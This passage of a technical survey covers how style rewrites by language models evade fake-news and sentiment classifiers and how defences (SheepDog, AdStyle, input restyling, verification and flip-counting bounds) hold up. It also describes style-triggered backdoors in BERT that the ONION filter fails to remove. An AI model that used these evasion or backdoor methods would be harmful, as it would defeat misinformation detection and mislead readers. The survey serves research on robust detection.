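Restyling fake news may be less effective against detectors trained to identify it. In the same study, a DeBERTa detector trained on ordinary GossipCop articles still identified 86.9% of fake articles rewritten in a neutral style, but it also misclassified 44.7% of real articles rewritten that way as fake.

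The difference between sensational and sober rewrites may have other explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may sound more alike than those of human tabloid writers. Singh and colleagues say their result may therefore reflect GPT-3.5's style as much as how the detectors work. Negative rewriting also altered facts in three of the ten articles the expert checked for Tahmasebi and colleagues. If GPT-3.5's sensational rewrites did the same, the detectors may have been right to label some rewritten real articles as fake.

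The study also has no control task. Having the models sort the same articles by topic would show whether sensational wording makes them worse at any task or only at judging truth. Singh and colleagues call this the most important remaining experiment.

### Tests on newer and larger models

*MANTIS* tests a wider range of models, including two with 70 and 72 billion parameters and the more recent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-5-mini rewrote the English articles without being told which were fake. It varied their style (mainstream or tabloid), their emotion (neutral or intense) and their framing (to inform the public or to get readers to engage with and share the story). Every detector lost accuracy under at least one kind of rewrite, and the untrained language models lost more than the trained detectors.

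The most damaging kind of rewrite differed between models. Among the articles that Llama-3.1-8B originally labelled correctly but mislabelled after only one kind of rewrite, the cause was style for 41, emotion for 42 and framing for 82. A test that changes only the publisher's style would miss most of these errors.

In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) had language models write 6,798 new fake articles rather than restyle existing ones. Some of the articles imitated pieces from established outlets. Advanced reasoning models caught nearly all the completely invented stories but did much worse when the falsehoods were subtle and mixed with accurate information. The imitations have no plain versions for comparison, so the test can't isolate the effect of style.

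Sensational news can be true. The gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested how often four leading models from early 2026 called real articles from GossipCop fake. GPT-5.2 did so for 20.9% of the entertainment gossip and 12.1% of the hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors, with no clear difference between the two kinds of news.

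To test whether style caused the gap, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 real gossip articles as hard news. If the gossipy style were the cause, the detectors should have called fewer of the rewritten articles fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five of the 50 fake both before and after the rewrite, correcting three errors and making three new ones. GPT-5.2 went from 11 false alarms to 16, correcting two and adding seven. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so this isn't good evidence that the rewriting made GPT-5.2 worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement.

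The models' explanations suggest that the false alarms were partly due to subject matter, which stays the same when an article is rewritten in a sober style. Lai read 85 explanations for false alarms by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Of these, 35 treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and 27 described entertainment journalism as an unreliable genre (six did both).

In the rewriting experiment, the hard-news versions were 40% shorter on average and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations, so they may have lost details that made the originals believable. The models' answers were also unstable. When Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 249 articles it had wrongly called fake, with the same instruction and its randomness setting at zero, it changed its answer on 94. Three corrections out of five could therefore easily have happened without any rewriting. The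 experiment also didn't test whether these four models would start to distrust real hard news rewritten as gossip.

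## Can a classifier be made robust to changes of style, and can that be guaranteed?

Training on restyled articles can make a fake-news detector much more robust to changes of style. With a training method called SheepDog, RoBERTa's score on restyled LUN articles rose from 52.47 to 85.63, and its score on unaltered articles rose too. A guarantee is much harder, because no formula describes all the texts that have the same content in another style. Researchers can only choose one rewriting system and estimate how often its rewrites flip a prediction.

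### Training on two versions of every article

Wu and colleagues developed SheepDog as a defence against their own publisher-style attack. It pairs each training article with two of GPT-3.5's rewrites, one drawn at random from the two sober tones and one from the two emotional tones. RoBERTa then classifies all three versions. Write ỹ for its prediction on the original, and ỹ_R and ỹ_F for its predictions on the sober and emotional versions. Training minimises

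L = L_news + L_style + L_attr.

L_news is the ordinary penalty for misclassifying the original article. L_style penalises different predictions for different versions of the same article:

L_style = ½ [KL(ỹ_R, ỹ) + KL(ỹ_F, ỹ)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose RoBERTa gives the original article a 90% probability of being fake. With the original as the reference, the divergence is 0 for a rewrite that also gets 90%, 0.37 for one that gets 50%, and 1.15 for one that gets 20%. Giving every article the same probability would also make the divergence zero, but L_news would then be high.

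For L_attr, GPT-3.5 picks out the faults of each fake training article from a list of four: lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and inconsistency with reputable sources. Real articles have none of these faults by definition. The detector learns to predict the faults as well as the label.

The table gives macro-F1 scores on the original articles and on set A, where real articles imitate the *National Enquirer* and fake ones imitate CNN.

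| Test articles | Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | RoBERTa | 87.40 | 74.05 | 82.12 |
| Original | SheepDog | 88.39 | 75.75 | 93.04 |
| Set A | RoBERTa | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
| Set A | SheepDog | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |
| Set A | SheepDog without the rewrites | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |
| Set A | SheepDog without the list of faults | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |

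Almost all of the improvement comes from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog does about as well as plain RoBERTa, and the list of faults adds less than a point in each collection. SheepDog still loses 7.4 points under attack on both PolitiFact and LUN. Its gain on PolitiFact is less certain than its gain on LUN, because 4.8 points is only about four of the 90 test articles.

Removing the rewrites also removes L_style, so this comparison can't show whether the detector needs the penalty or just the additional training text. Two other results suggest both help. Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-13B on the original articles, with and without the rewrites as ordinary extra examples. The rewrites raised its score on set A by 7 to 8 points in every collection, although it still reached only 42.22 on LUN. UDA, a version of BERT trained to give consistent answers on back-translated text, scored 62.23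 on LUN's set A, compared with 56.35 for plain BERT and 80.36 for SheepDog built on BERT. Training for consistency across changes of tone therefore seems to have helped much more than training for consistency across ordinary paraphrases.

### Why the rewrites weaken a style cue

In the earlier example of a style cue, 80 of 100 fake articles and 20 of 100 real ones were sensational, so a sensational style was four times as common among the fakes. If we add a sober and a sensational version of every article, the training data contain 180 sensational fakes and 120 sensational real articles, so the style is only 1.5 times as common among the fakes. L_style goes further by penalising the detector whenever its prediction depends on the tone.

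Ignoring style should make a detector less accurate on ordinary articles, where style is correlated with the label and so is useful evidence. Suppose style alone gives the right answer 80% of the time and content alone 75%, and the two are independent within each class. When they disagree, the best guess follows style, so a detector that uses both is right 80% of the time, while one that ignores style is right 75% of the time. If an attacker swaps the two styles, the first detector's accuracy falls to 20% and the second's stays at 75%.

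SheepDog shows no such loss, and on unaltered LUN articles it gained almost 11 points. As noted earlier, it is doubtful that this gain arises because the test articles come from new publishers. Extra paraphrases don't explain it either, since UDA scored only 82.94 on the same articles. The gain may therefore depend on something particular to LUN.

### Does the gain carry over to new styles and rewriting models?

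Training on tones that resemble the attack seems to work best. Wu and colleagues retrained SheepDog with one sober tone and one emotional tone at a time, then tested it on set A.

| Sober tone in training | Emotional tone in training | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and professional | Emotionally triggering | 79.02 | 74.22 | 77.42 |
| Objective and professional | Sensational | 79.93 | 74.16 | 86.18 |
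| Neutral | Emotionally triggering | 80.36 | 73.55 | 76.77 |
| Neutral | Sensational | 79.71 | 74.01 | 85.55 |

On LUN, training on "sensational" articles gave a score almost 9 points higher than training on "emotionally triggering" ones, while the choice of sober tone changed the score by less than a point. This is probably because the attack makes real articles imitate the *National Enquirer*, a sensational tabloid. Even the worst combination scored over 10 points higher than the best rival detector, so much of the gain carries over to a tone the training didn't include.

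The gain also carries over when different models restyle the training and test articles. When LLaMA2 replaced GPT-3.5 in SheepDog's training, the detector scored 81.87 on the LUN articles that GPT-3.5 had restyled, about 4 points lower than when it was trained with GPT-3.5.

Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, replace SheepDog's fixed list of tones with a search for instructions that confuse the detector. Their method, AdStyle, repeats these steps for ten rounds:

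1. Show GPT-3.5 earlier rewriting instructions with their scores, and ask for 30 new ones.
2. Use each instruction to rewrite 30 training articles, and calculate |0.5 − AUC| for the detector on the results. A low score means that the detector is close to guessing.
3. Choose three instructions that confuse the detector, differ from one another, and preserve the meaning according to GPT-3.5.
4. Rewrite the whole training set with these three instructions, and train the detector on the originals and rewrites.

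One instruction selected in the first round was to use "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror", which would probably change the claims in a political report. Park and colleagues rely on GPT-3.5 and automatic similarity scores to check whether the meaning is preserved.

AdStyle was compared with SheepDog and an ordinary detector on PolitiFact under several attacks. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

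| How the attacker rewrites the articles | Ordinary detector | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 imitates four publishers (average) | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| Gemini-Pro imitates the same publishers (average) | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.912 |
| A language model tries to hide the article's label | 0.888 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| A language model summarises the article | 0.852 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| A language model imitates a sample CNN article | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.943 |
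| A paraphraser trained to mislead detectors | 0.831 | 0.900 | 0.921 |

Both defences help against every attack, including those that neither used in training. AdStyle's lead over SheepDog shrinks from 0.039 to 0.022 when Gemini-Pro rewrites the articles, so part of its advantage may be specific to GPT-3.5's writing. On the larger GossipCop collection, AdStyle leads by only 0.005 when GPT-3.5 imitates publishers. Its advantage is clearer when labelled articles are scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training data, AdStyle scored 0.783 under attack and SheepDog scored 0.653.

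The selection in step 3 matters less than the search for new instructions. Choosing three of the 30 candidates at random lowered the average score under attack only from 0.940 to 0.930, a small difference for a test set of about 155 articles. Hiding the earlier scores from GPT-3.5 lowered the average to 0.883. On unaltered PolitiFact articles, AdStyle scored 0.946 and the ordinary detector 0.936, so here too the defence did not visibly hurt performance.

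These tests don't measure what happens when an attacker keeps trying. In the simple model of StyleAdv's search, an attacker who tries many rewrites can still fool a detector that withstands 19 of every 20.

### Restyling the input before classification

Qi and colleagues suggest two defences but test neither. The first is to add restyled texts to the classifier's training data, which SheepDog and AdStyle later did for news. The second is to restyle every incoming text before classifying it, in the hope of removing whatever would mislead the classifier. They warn that this could have side effects on normal texts.

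The side effects could be large if STRAP restyles the inputs. GPT-4's accuracy on film reviews fell by about 4 to 11 points after a single restyling by STRAP with random word choice, and this defence would restyle every review, including the great majority that nobody had tampered with. Suppose the defence lowers accuracy by 4 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 50 points on attacked ones. Overall accuracy would rise only if more than 4/54, or about 7%, of all inputs were attacks. With a loss of 11 points on ordinary inputs, the threshold would be 18%. A newer language model might preserve the meaning better and lower these thresholds.

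The defence also has to remove the attacker's style, which STRAP's paraphraser does only partly. If an adversarial rewrite has lost the reviewer's opinion, a second rewrite can't recover it.

An attacker can also search against the whole system. StyleAdv needs only the final label, so it works the same way whether the classifier receives the submitted text or a restyled version of it. If the restyling is random, the attacker may succeed by submitting the same text several times. A majority vote over several restyled versions would make the label more stable but require more computation for every input.

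Qi and colleagues tested a simpler filter, ONION, which deletes suspicious words from a text before classification, against their backdoor attacks. With BERT on film reviews, it cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by rare words from 100% to 24.6%. For a backdoor triggered by biblical style, the rate fell only from 94.7% to 94.6%, because deleting a few words leaves the style of a sentence largely intact. ONION also lowered an unattacked classifier's accuracy from 91.7% to 90.4%.

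### When two versions should get different labels

SheepDog's L_style assumes that an article and its rewrites have the same true label. If style helps determine the label, this assumption is false and the penalty trains the classifier to make mistakes. In formality classification, for example, it would penalize the classifier for correctly giving a formal letter and its casual rewrite different labels.

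A classifier that always gives both versions of a text the same label must be wrong about at least one of them whenever their true labels differ. If readers label the two versions differently in 20 of 100 pairs, the classifier makes at least 20 mistakes on the 200 texts, an error rate of at least 10%.

The same problem arises when the rewriting system changes the content. If GPT-3.5 softens a false claim until it is true, L_style still pushes the detector towards calling the result fake. When GPT-3.5 itself checked the central claims, more than a tenth of the comparisons failed, so some rewrites may have had the wrong label during training. Researchers could reduce this risk by having people check a sample of rewrites for each tone and dropping the tones that often change the correct label.

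Penalising a hate speech classifier for giving different predictions for the same tweet in two dialects could reduce its bias against African American English. But if a word is more offensive in one dialect than in the other, the penalty would teach the classifier to ignore that difference.

### Defining the allowed rewrites with a generator

A robustness guarantee has to state which changes it covers. For images, researchers often guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same for every picture within a distance ε of the original. No such distance limit works for restyled text, as the film-review example at the start showed.

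Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose learning the set of allowed changes from examples. They start with pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, and train a generator g that turns x into altered versions. The generator also takes a list of numbers z, which controls the alteration. The allowed set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The limit ε now applies to z rather than to the distance between x and its altered version. For photographs, a small change in z might turn fog into blur and alter almost every pixel.

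Wong and Kolter give two tests of the quality of such a set. The first, the "necessary subset" property, requires that for each original x and its real altered version x̃, S(x) contain some x′ within distance δ of x̃. The second, "sufficient likelihood", requires the generator to produce such altered examples with high enough probability when z is random.

Their experiments use images. They trained a classifier on small photographs with corruptions such as fog and blur, using the worst changes that a search could find in the learned set. With the widest of their three limits, this classifier was right on 55.6% of these worst cases, compared with 17.8% for one trained on ordinary corrupted photographs and 10.1% for one trained on clean photographs. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 94.6%, just below the 95.2% from standard training.

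The trade-off was clearer in the second experiment, where the task was to identify the materials in photographs of rooms under different lighting. Compared with training on the real lighting variations, training against the learned set raised accuracy under the worst lighting from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary changes of lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

A style transfer system is also a generator, with the style and random seed taking the place of z. But the method is difficult to apply to text. Pairs with the same content in different styles are scarce, so Krishna and colleagues had to create their own. The necessary subset test also needs a measure of distance, and a small distance between two sentences doesn't guarantee that they have the same label.

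A generator that passed both tests could still produce bad rewrites, because the tests only check that good examples are present and likely enough. For example, a set containing every English sentence would pass the first test. Human readers would need to check the rewrites separately to exclude those that change the true label.

### Proving robustness for a region of sentence vectors

Another approach is to convert a sentence into a vector and prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around that vector. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) tests this on two tasks, recognising questions about whether the speaker is a robot and recognising medical queries. The classifier is a small network that receives each sentence as 30 numbers. Verification programs attempt the proof, which must cover every point in the region, including the infinitely many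 that correspond to no sentence.

The regions must be small enough for the proof to succeed but large enough to contain other sentences. The table compares tiny cubes around each sentence, larger cubes, and boxes that each enclose a sentence together with automatically altered versions of it. ERAN and Marabou are verification programs. The last column shows how many of a large set of altered sentences fell inside the regions.

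| Regions | Task | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | Robot questions | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | Medical queries | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Robot questions | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Medical queries | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around word-level changes | Robot questions | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
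| Boxes around sentence-level rewrites | Medical queries | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The tiny cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless: for medical queries, they contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. The boxes are a better compromise, especially for medical queries. This supports using generated rewrites to define a region.

The last column appears to count sentences in every region, whether or not the proof succeeded there. In the same experiments, one huge region contained 50.91% of the altered robot questions, although neither the region nor any guarantee based on it could be verified. The boxes contained 47.67% of the altered questions, but the share covered by a proof could be much lower, since at most 11.69% of those boxes passed verification.

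Most of the alterations were typos and single-word changes, which are far milder than a change of style. They included negation, which does not affect the label when the task is to recognise questions about being a robot ("Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a robot?" belong to the same class) but would often reverse it in a film review. The allowed changes therefore have to be chosen separately for each task.

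A proof of robustness can also guarantee a wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If this sentence fell inside a verified region, the classifier would be guaranteed to misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues call the wider mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences the "embedding gap".

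### Counting flips in random rewrites

A weaker guarantee is available for classifiers of any size. Take one review and one generator with fixed settings, draw N independent rewrites, and count the flips. If each rewrite has a chance p of flipping the prediction, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest flip rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

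With no flips in 300 rewrites, p is below about 1%. An attacker with 50 tries could still succeed with a chance of up to

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.05^(50/300) ≈ 39%.

The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

| Rewrites tested, with no flips | Upper limit on the flip rate | Upper limit on the success of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 91.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
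| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Keeping the attacker's chance below 5% for one review therefore takes about 2,900 rewrites without a flip. Testing all 1,821 SST-2 test reviews this way would take about 5.3 million classifications, and each limit would still have its own 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all 1,821 limits hold at once, each review would need about 10,200 rewrites without a flip.

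These numbers are similar to those in randomised smoothing, an established family of methods that classify many randomly altered copies of a text and use the most common answer. The methods that Casadio and colleagues list draw between 5,000 and about 30,000 samples. The guarantees of these methods are stronger in one respect, because they cover every change in a defined set instead of only random ones, but the sets consist only of changes to words or characters.

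The flip-counting limit holds only if the attacker draws rewrites the same way as the tester. If the 300 test rewrites were divided equally among five styles, only 60 were biblical. An attacker who used only biblical rewrites could then have up to a 91.8% chance of success, as in the first row of the table. A different rewriting system, or the same one with more random word choice, would need a new test. The limit also fails if the attacker trains the generator to cause flips. Such training made one paraphrasing model about eight times as successful.

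A lack of flips doesn't show that the rewrites kept their true label or that the classifier is accurate. A classifier that labels every text positive would pass the test on every positive review. If the generator reversed the opinion in 2.4% of its rewrites, a perfect classifier would flip on about seven out of 300 and fail.

Human readers can correct for this by checking every flipped prediction and counting only those where the true label stayed the same, which takes little work when flips are rare. If they found no such cases in 2,920 rewrites, the 5% limit would apply to valid adversarial examples from that generator. They would also have to check a sample of the rewrites that didn't flip the prediction, to find out how often the classifier had missed a real change of label.
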